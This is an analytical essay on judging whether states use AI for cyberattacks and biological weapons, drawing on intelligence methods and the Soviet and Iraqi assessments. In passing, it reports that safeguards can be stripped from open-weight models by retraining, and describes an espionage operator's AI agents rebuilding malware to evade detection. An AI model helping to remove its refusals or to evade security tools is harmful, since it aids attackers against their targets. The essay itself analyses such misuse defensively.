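# Judging whether states will use advanced AI for cyber and biological attacks

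## What an analyst must show, and what outsiders can see

Governments and private analysts try to judge whether states use, or will use, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. They focus mostly on China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and the United States. Their methods come partly from intelligence analysis and arms control. Newer methods include tests of AI models and AI companies' published reports of how people have abused their products. Governments need these judgements to set export controls, plan defences and decide how far to cooperate with a rival against shared dangers. The American-Chinese talks on AI in 2026 made the question of cooperation pressing.

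Suppose a rival's military medical laboratory buys AI software for protein design. The software proposes new proteins that should take a chosen shape or bind to a chosen target. Researchers use it to look for vaccines, antidotes and sensors. Some toxins are proteins, so a weapons programme might want the same software. An analyst has the purchase notice and must tell a minister what it means.

An analyst in Beijing faces the same puzzle with American purchases. DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for proposals in *Protean* (2026) on ways to restore the function of proteins that chemical weapons attack, and followed it in August with *Protein ENGineering (PENG)* (2026). Chinese specialists do read such material. *Progress in biotechnology projects of DARPA in 2024* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the agency's work in the journal *Military Medical Sciences*. Specialists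 call a tool or line of research dual-use when it serves hostile purposes as well as peaceful or defensive ones, and protein design is one of the clearest examples.

### Five separate claims

The claim that a rival state "has AI for biological weapons" could mean five things: a model can help with such work, the state has access to that model, the state intends to use it offensively, the state has already done so, or the state carried out a particular attack. These claims need different evidence, and an analyst who has established one may still know very little about the others.

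Capability means what a model or an actor can do, whether or not it does it. Testers usually look for uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with AI than with their other available means. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds mixed evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks and cautions that a high benchmark score does not establish that anyone could complete an experiment from start to finish. Uplift may also vary with what the user already knows. State laboratories employ trained biologists, so results from novices do not directly apply to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, concludes that general-purpose models can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, but that substantial uncertainty remains about how much they raise the overall risk.

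Access is usually the easiest claim to establish about a state. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, it can watch how people use it, tighten the filters and close accounts. It has no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that nobody can recall such a model after release. A user who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by disabling its filters and retraining it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose capable models anyone can download. Most specialised biological AI tools are open-weight as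 well. The laboratory in the example could probably have downloaded something comparable without leaving a purchase notice.

Intent, what an actor plans or has decided to do with a capability, is much harder to establish. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that an observer can infer almost nothing about a user's intent from the use of a biological tool. Leaders form that intent far from the laboratory, in pursuit of security or prestige or out of bureaucratic rivalry, and it can change when those goals change. The scientists who ordered the software may not know of any decision to build a weapon, and leaders may not have made one yet. In an essay collection on how to make biological weapons unattractive, NTI concluded that controls on materials and knowledge will probably not stop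 many states, because they have the money and the science is dual-use, and that incentives deserve more study.

Evidence that AI was used in an attack may not establish who used it, and this gap is clearest in computer attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the developer of the Claude models, describes an espionage operator who had AI agents check whether security products detected their malicious software and rebuild it when they did. The company identified more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and Europe. It had good evidence of use because the activity ran through its own model. Attribution, working out who was behind an attack with a stated degree of confidence, rested on less direct signs: a Russian-speaking operator, targets and methods that fit Russian state espionage, and a match with public reporting on the hacking group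 Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic also warns investigators that skill is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because a lone activist, several criminals and a state operator had each kept up campaigns that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people.

### Probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies share a vocabulary for judgements of this kind. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive gives analysts two sets of words for seven degrees of probability and discourages mixing the sets.

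| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level describes how good the analyst thinks the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Someone who has examined a fair coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, but someone who puts the chance of an offensive programme at 50% because they know almost nothing should have low confidence. To keep readers from confusing confidence with likelihood, the directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. The analyst in the example might write, "The laboratory is unlikely to be part of an offensive programme.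 We have low confidence in this judgement, because we have one purchase notice and no information from inside."

Confidence levels have no numerical definitions like those in the table. A research paper from the National Intelligence University traces the problem to the 2007 version of the directive, which required analysts to state confidence levels but did not define them, so agencies used the term inconsistently. The 2015 version lists factors that confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but sets no threshold for "moderate" or "high". Two agencies that both report moderate confidence may therefore mean different things.

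The directive also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgement. Under the directive, they should not avoid hard judgements for fear of being wrong.

### Competing hypotheses

The best-known procedure for weighing alternatives comes from Richards Heuer, whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects work he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* starts from the observation that analysts often pick the answer they suspect is right, look for support, find plenty, and fail to notice that most of it would fit other answers equally well. According to Dhami et al. (2019), the intelligence agencies adopted techniques of this kind to curb bias after failures such as the misjudgement of Iraq's weapons.

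Heuer's procedure has eight steps. The analyst first collects hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. For the protein laboratory, these might be a weapons programme, defence against other people's weapons, ordinary medical research, or defensive work that leaders could convert later. The last may fit China. A bibliography by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises an article by Al Mauroni and Glen Cross, who argue that open sources do not prove an active offensive programme but that China's leaders could shift the country's dual-use research towards weapons. The analyst should also consider deception, and keep it on the list until something disproves it, because a well-run deception leaves little evidence.

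Next, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions. For each hypothesis, they ask what they should see if it were true, and they also list what is missing. In the third step, the analyst draws up a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then works along each row, marking whether the item fits each hypothesis. This shows how well each item distinguishes between the hypotheses, which Heuer calls its diagnosticity. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps to identify the illness. The software purchase likewise hardly helps to distinguish between the hypotheses. In the fourth step, the analyst rewords or merges hypotheses where necessary and sets aside evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between them.

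The analyst waits until then to read down the columns and try to refute each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks highest, even if another has more evidence in its favour. The sixth step is to ask how the conclusion would change if the few pieces of evidence it depends on were false or planted. The analyst then reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and finally names future events that would show the judgement going wrong. For the laboratory, one such event might be a move of its staff to a closed military site, while open publication of its results might support the judgement.

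Heuer uses India's 1998 nuclear tests to show what the method would have added. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. That left the hypothesis of a test unproven but did not disprove it, and India had good reason to hide its preparations. Before writing "there is no evidence that", an analyst should therefore ask whether evidence would be visible if the claim were true. Heuer does not promise that the method will produce the right answer. The ratings still come from people's judgement, and the matrix looks equally orderly whether those ratings are good or poor.

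### A worked example with invented numbers

Heuer suggests that analysts can replace the pluses and minuses with probabilities, then calculate how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. For brevity, this example has only two hypotheses, that the laboratory belongs to an offensive programme or that its work is defensive. All the numbers are invented.

Before the purchase, the analyst puts the odds of an offensive programme at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. New evidence changes the odds by a simple rule, known as Bayes' rule:

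new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if offensive ÷ chance of seeing it if defensive)

An offensive programme would be 90% likely to buy the software, and a defensive one 80% likely. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, so the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.28 and the probability from 20% to 22%, which is still "unlikely" in the directive's terms. Instead of the purchase notice, the analyst might have a defector's account of weapons work, which has a 30% chance of turning up if the programme is offensive and a 1% chance if it is defensive. The ratio is then 30, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 7.5 and the probability from 20% to 88%, which is "very likely".

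| Invented evidence, each starting from 20% | Chance if offensive | Chance if defensive | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory buys protein-design software | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| Defector describes weapons work | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| Same account, but false defectors are common | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| No defector comes forward | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 15% |

The purchase was by far the more predictable event, but it is nearly worthless as evidence because a defensive laboratory would have made it too. Further purchases of this kind add less evidence than they seem to. Ten with the same ratio would bring the probability to about 45% if they were independent, but a single decision to modernise the laboratory would explain all ten.

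The defector's account is strong evidence only if false accounts are rare. If exiles invent stories so often that the chance of hearing one about a defensive laboratory is 10%, the same testimony puts the probability of a secret programme at 43%. Most secret programmes in this example produce no defector, so the absence of one lowers the probability only slightly, to 15%.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence that follows. An analyst who started at 1 to 99 would reach 23% after hearing the same credible defector. Two analysts can therefore agree on every piece of evidence and still disagree about the programme, because they started with different views of the state.

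### Why hacking and biological weapons differ

The starting odds that a state will use cyberattacks are high, because states break into one another's networks every day without going to war over it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the campaigns known as Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon as signs that China already monitors American telecommunications and could disrupt American infrastructure. An analyst hardly needs to prove that a major state is willing to hack, but still has to establish who carried out a given intrusion, how much AI added to it, and whether the intruders came to spy or to gain hidden access for later sabotage (known as prepositioning). The victim can at least examine its own network for evidence.

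No state admits to having biological weapons. Paxton describes them as potentially devastating and cheap to produce, but slow and unpredictable compared with other arms. A contagious agent may spread to the attacker's own population. Even an outbreak would not by itself prove an attack, since investigators would first have to rule out a natural origin or an accident. Most of the dispute is therefore about a state's intent, years before any use, and concerns work that outsiders cannot inspect.

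Under international law, the legality of biological work also depends on its purpose. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, covers much more. UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, from a UN disarmament centre, explains that the convention's members may never develop, make, stockpile, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins unless peaceful purposes, including protection and disease prevention, justify the kind and the amount. Members also may not have weapons or delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN disarmament office's summary, also lists a duty to destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, and a ban on transfers.

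The exemption for protective work is hard to do without, since people who develop vaccines, treatments and detectors need to study dangerous organisms. It also means that holding the same organism can be lawful or unlawful, depending on what its owners want it for and whether the quantity fits that purpose. The article does not list research among the forbidden acts, so the early stages of a programme are especially hard to classify. The Convention also has no inspection system that a suspicious state could use to check.

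NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) proposes avoiding the demand for proof by sorting biological facilities into four risk tiers, instead of ruling each one compliant or not. The tiers would be based on observable indicators and range from compliant, low-risk sites to opaque ones that suggest deliberate misuse or dangerous misconduct. Graded findings would suit the evidence better, but someone would still need enough access to observe the indicators, and a government with something to hide has strong reason to refuse it.

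### What outsiders can see

People without access to secret intelligence work from public material, and procurement notices are among the richest sources. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Some were surprisingly specific. In one, the military sought AI to stress-test encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Such a tool could help China secure its own networks or read old Japanese traffic, so dual use is a problem in computing too. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, which suggests experiments. The set contains no classified documents, and the researchers could not learn from it whether any project worked or whether the military adopted the results. In the cyber requests, they could not always tell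 whether the buyer wanted AI at all. The notices have since disappeared from the web, and the researchers cite none of them individually, so readers cannot easily check the interpretation. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* uses 2,857 notices of contracts awarded. These are closer to real activity because they identify who won the work, but they do not show what the buyer did with it.

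Scientific papers let outsiders see methods, institutions and sometimes funding. *All Academy of Military Medical Science articles*, an index page from the magazine The Microbiologist, lists work on a language model trained on viral proteins that predicts how viruses adapt. A health service would want such forecasts for early warning, and a weapons programme might want them too. Scientists can leave out failed experiments, and a government can stop publication when work becomes sensitive. An analyst may therefore learn more from a topic's disappearance from the journals than from the papers themselves, although it may only mean that funding ended. Patents have similar gaps. An inventor must describe the invention but need not show that anyone uses it. Applications commonly become public about 18 months after filing, and governments can keep military ones secret.

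Threat reports, in which companies describe hostile activity they found on their own or their customers' systems, come closest to direct evidence of use, but their coverage is narrow. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not what they do with a downloaded model, and it describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, it attributes activity "where the evidence allows".

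The five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report leave much to interpretation. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described research that could aid weapons development, with some cases linked to Iran. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, went further and called the cases state-sponsored in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that the users had hidden their countries. A vaccine researcher in Iran or China would also have to do this, because Anthropic does not offer Claude there. According to Paxton, the company considered such concealment together with the pathogens involved and the credibility of the institutions. In one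 case, its filters let the answers through because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening a pathogen, as vaccine developers do.

Model tests provide evidence only about capability. Developers and government institutes ask a model set questions, have experts try to get dangerous help from it, or run trials that compare people working with and without it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An analyst cannot learn from this statement whether any such programme exists or has tried the model.

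Official statements are the easiest material to find and often the least diagnostic. In his sample matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Heuer gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, since Saddam might have said the same thing whatever he planned. Similarly, a government would deny having a biological weapons programme whether or not it had one. The Soviet Union did so for years while concealing the largest such programme ever built.

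## The Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons assessments

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that formally look after the treaty. American intelligence agencies came to suspect that the Soviet Union was violating it, but they underestimated how much. In 2002 the same agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, but it had none. Defectors, inspectors and, in Iraq, an occupying army later revealed enough to check how the analysts had reasoned.

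### A new programme behind the treaty

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates a second and far more ambitious programme to about 1972, the year the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Its scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to look for strains better suited to war than natural ones. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme a few years earlier, in November 1969. In 1973 Moscow set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose institutes worked on weapons. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the effort continued under the Russian Federation at least into the 1990s.

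Outsiders still know little about what Soviet leaders meant to do with these weapons. The official documents remain classified, and most of what is known comes from Biopreparat's scientists and managers. Zilinskas points out that even the managers lacked the clearance to learn how the Politburo and the General Staff made their decisions.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by inhaling spores. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19.

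A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, summarises a CIA report from the same month that treated a weapons accident as one possible explanation and found too little evidence to allege a treaty violation. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

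By March 1980 the agencies were much more confident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* blamed an accident at the military facility and argued that the number of victims implied more of the agent than peaceful work would need. The agencies considered and rejected other explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme, and put a "high probability" on an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented from the finding of an active programme. It accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw inadequate evidence that the facility was currently producing them.

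Soviet officials said that people had eaten contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak presented this account in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases.

Some American scientists found the Soviet explanation believable, most prominently Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing advocate of a ban on biological weapons. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence, and he had several reasons to doubt it. The evidence was mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Anthrax was endemic in the region, and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The same agencies had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow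 rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. According to Wampler and Blanton, Meselson told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

The agencies were also wrong about how some victims had been infected. People kept dying for nearly two months, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores, so analysts supposed that inhaled spores had killed the early victims and infected meat had killed the later ones. Meselson noticed that the agencies' sources offered no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made him trust those sources less.

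### Mapping the victims against the wind

Meselson could not take a team to the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team visited in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, from gravestones, from notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies, and from interviews with survivors and relatives. The interviewers asked where each victim had been during the day in the first week of April.

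In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) had home and work addresses for 66 patients and could place 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes at an army base inside the strip. One family had a diary showing that the classes began on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

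The team then obtained weather records from the city's airport. On 2 April the wind blew along the line for most of the day. For the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop, so a single release could explain the long series of deaths without infected meat. The autopsies also showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

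A matrix of the kind Heuer recommends shows which evidence told the explanations apart.

| Evidence | Infected meat | Leak from defensive work | Leak from weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock nearby died of anthrax | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Official silence and a visit by the defence minister | Fits less well | Fits | Fits |
| Autopsies show inhaled anthrax | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Victims lie along one day's wind | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
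| Insider describes industrial production at the site | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

The map ruled out the meat as the source but did not show what the laboratory was for. Meselson and colleagues acknowledged that the activities at the compound "remained to be learned", which in effect left open the possibility of lawful vaccine research. Much of the later argument was about quantity, because only a small leak would fit defensive work. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had said in 1986 that as much as 10 kilograms escaped, and a veteran of the old American weapons programme recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the new figure. Both sides had to assume how many spores it takes to kill a person, which nobody knew well.

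Insiders gave better evidence of purpose. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological warfare installation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and he told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. But in 1998 a Russian general said that he had modelled the outbreak on a computer and that the highest-scoring explanation was sabotage meant to discredit the institute.

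### Defectors, visits and a failed agreement

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed research at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), by David Kelly, gives the fullest account of what followed. Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all the visits it describes. By his account, Britain and the United States already had an impressive collection of intelligence on the Soviet programme by the mid-1980s, but it did not get their leaders' attention until Pasechnik defected. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited a British-American team to see Biopreparat.

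The parties spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four sites that Pasechnik knew well. At one, officials closed the plague laboratories to the visitors on the pretext of quarantine. At another, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Alibek took part on the Soviet side and, after his own defection, confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

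The three governments formalised the process in September 1992 with the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia acknowledged the offensive programme, said it had ended it, and accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time. British and American teams visited four sites in 1993 and 1994, one of which they had already seen in 1991. At the three new sites they found signs of work after 1975, when the convention took effect, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and room for weapons-filling lines. These were stronger evidence of a weapons programme than fermenters alone would have been, because a vaccine factory also needs fermenters but has much less use for a hardened building with space to fill bombs.

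The American and British inspectors never got into the military laboratories. Russia also defined each site by its legal boundaries, so a team could inspect a suspicious building next door only by giving up one of its other visits. In return, Russian teams inspected an American government laboratory, two plants of the drug company Pfizer, and a British vaccine company. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the inspectors in. The talks petered out, and in April 1996 a letter from the Russian foreign minister went unanswered.

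Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about those sites and supported the charge that Moscow had broken the treaty, but produced no "smoking gun". The visits left Western experts divided over whether the Russian programme was running, dormant or finished.

### Iraq and the source called Curveball

British and American experts could compare Pasechnik's account with what they found in the buildings he described. They had no such check on the Iraqi engineer who most influenced American views of Iraq's biological weapons.

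In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint statement of their judgements. They said with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, that all key parts of its offensive programme were active, and that most of the programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. They also said that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and probably disposed of the remaining bulk agent by 1992. It found no evidence of mobile production. Two trailers that the CIA had taken for mobile weapons plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

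The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported on the failure in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq traces the judgement about biological weapons mainly to one man, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed the results to the DIA, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA saw its role as passing on the information and did not try to check who he was or whether he had seen what he claimed. The foreign service refused to let Americans question him, partly because, it said, he spoke no English. An American officer who met him once, in May 2000, found that he appeared to have a hangover and spoke English very well.

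The wording grew firmer even though the evidence hardly changed. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts stated that production continued. A year later the estimate attributed its information about the mobile facilities to "multiple sensitive sources", but apart from Curveball these were only three informants, who had each provided one report. The DIA had already warned that one of the three was a fabricator but had failed to withdraw his report. Another took back his story in 2003.

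### How the analysts reasoned about Iraq

The analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq. Before the Gulf War they had guessed it might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons effort, defected the same year. Iraq then admitted to making more than 30,000 litres. The inspectors left in 1998, and the agencies had almost no reliable information after that.

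Three explanations fitted this history. Iraq might have been hiding a large active programme, it might have kept some scientists and equipment so it could start again, or it might have given up its weapons but still been hiding its past programme. The Iraq Survey Group's findings were closest to a mix of the last two. The group judged that small-scale work continued under the intelligence service after 1996, but found no direct evidence of plans for a new programme or of military work on biological agents.

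Iraq's dual-use factories did little to distinguish between these explanations, and neither did its obstruction of inspectors, since Saddam had something to hide under all of them. Curveball's reports could have distinguished between them if they were true, so checking him was the most important task. His supporters at the CIA pointed out that his accounts were detailed, that his designs would work and that some of the buildings he described existed. In a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer replied that the buildings showed only that he had been there, and that he could have taken some of the rest from public sources. Her division chief had heard from the foreign intelligence service's representative that Curveball might be a fabricator. The analyst defending him prevailed, and Secretary of State Colin Powell described the alleged mobile laboratories to the UN Security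 Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA did not withdraw the reports until May 2004.

Evidence against Curveball had been available earlier, in satellite images that showed a wall across the path he said the trailers had used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In a memo to a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile units were well hidden. The WMD Commission found that analysts seemed never to have considered that the searches had failed because there was nothing to find.

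The CIA's inference was wrong because, under the rule for updating odds, a failed search cannot make a hidden programme more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden programme would escape a search nine times in ten, and that a search always fails when there is no programme. Each failed search should then multiply the odds of a programme by 0.9, and ten independent failures would cut them by almost two thirds. The failures would count for much less if the searches all relied on the same poor information. The Iraq analysts were right to consider deception, as Heuer advises, but they used it to explain away all contrary evidence, so nothing could disprove the hypothesis that Iraq was hiding a programme.

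The WMD Commission blamed the agencies for turning a reasonable hypothesis into a presumption, so that they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, and for not telling policymakers how weak the evidence was. For example, the estimate described Curveball as "credible", but analysts meant only that his story was technically plausible. The commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq, or for failing to learn what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, and its mandate did not cover how policymakers used those judgements.

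Analysts had learned from the Soviet case that a state could hide an enormous programme behind civilian institutes, and from Iraq that it had been able to deceive them before 1991. Both lessons were correct, but they made it easier for analysts to conclude wrongly in 2002 that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme.

### Can anyone make agreements with a cheat?

Soviet leaders violated the biological treaty, which had no inspections, on a vast scale for more than 15 years, but during part of that period they complied fairly well with nuclear agreements that had them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its medium-range ground-launched missiles. By the deadline of June 1991, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. However, American officials learned in 1990 that Moscow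 had supplied missiles of a banned type to three of its allies without mentioning them in the negotiations. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads under its counting rules, and Russia, which inherited the Soviet obligations, met the limit on time in 2001. The State Department reported in 2010 that Russia had stayed within START's central limits throughout the treaty's 15 years, although several smaller disputes remained unsettled when it expired.

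Gorbachev's government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors while Biopreparat was still working on biological weapons. A government that cheats on one agreement will not necessarily cheat on others, but people disagree about why Moscow treated the two agreements so differently.

Supporters of verification credit the inspectors, and their best evidence comes from Iraq. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam at first meant to keep part of his biological programme after the Gulf War, but he ordered the stocks destroyed in 1991 because the UN inspections were more intrusive than he had expected. Inspectors also forced Iraq's admissions in 1995 and supervised the destruction of its main biological plant in 1996. The later history of the INF treaty also supports their view. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing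 a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation.

Sceptics reply that missiles are easier to count than biological weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no inspectors on the ground, but satellites caught the Soviet Union breaking it because the violation was a huge radar station in Siberia. Biological weapons programmes offer few such targets. According to an openDemocracy article, even what inspectors find at a biotechnology site may be inconclusive, since peaceful and hostile work need much of the same equipment. The United States made a related argument in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the main US objections were that the protocol would not verify compliance effectively, would give cheats political cover, and would expose commercial and biodefence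 secrets. The Iraqi case also supports the sceptics, because UN inspectors worked there for seven years with powers that no major state would accept and still could not convince Washington that the weapons were gone.

Moscow also had different incentives under the two kinds of treaty. If it had cheated openly on the INF treaty, it could have expected American missiles to return to Europe. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so Moscow got that benefit whether it complied or not. Because the treaties differed in weapons and incentives as well as inspections, comparing them cannot show how much the inspectors achieved by themselves. Iraq's 1991 decision is better evidence that inspection can change a government's behavior, even on biological weapons, but Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions.

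Inspections also burden the accuser. Moscow insisted on visits in return for those it allowed, and Kelly believes that the drug industry's anger over these return visits contributed to the American rejection of the protocol. Suspicion also disrupted American funding to reduce the danger from Russia's old weapons complex, work that benefited both countries. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) reports that in April 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the biological convention, and that this decision held up the work.

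## American findings on biological programmes today

Every year, the US government publicly makes the kind of judgement that held up American funding in 2002. Congress requires the president to report on whether other countries, and the United States itself, keep their arms control agreements. The State Department writes the report using evidence from the intelligence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence has to concur. The April 2025 edition, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), covers events in 2024. It was still the latest when The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* cited it in early 2026.

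The department uses "violation" only when the United States has determined that a country broke a binding agreement. It uses "compliance concern" when the United States has reason to believe a country may have done so, but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a determination. It defines a state biological warfare programme narrowly, as an effort, approved by the country's leaders, to obtain agents for possible use as weapons. Skilled scientists and suitable laboratories alone do not count as a programme. The public can read only the unclassified version, and the department warns that some findings may appear only in secret annexes.

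### Four countries

The findings refer to two articles of the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I bans biological weapons, and Article II requires states to destroy or convert old ones. The department uses "BW" to mean biological weapons or biological warfare.

| Country | The department's words | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | "maintains an offensive biological warfare program and is in violation of its obligations" | Violation of Articles I and II |
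| North Korea | "has an offensive BW program and is in violation of its obligations" | Violation of Articles I and II |
| Iran | "has not abandoned its intention" to work on agents and toxins for attack | Concern about Article I |
| China | "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications" | Concern about Article I; too little information to judge Article II |

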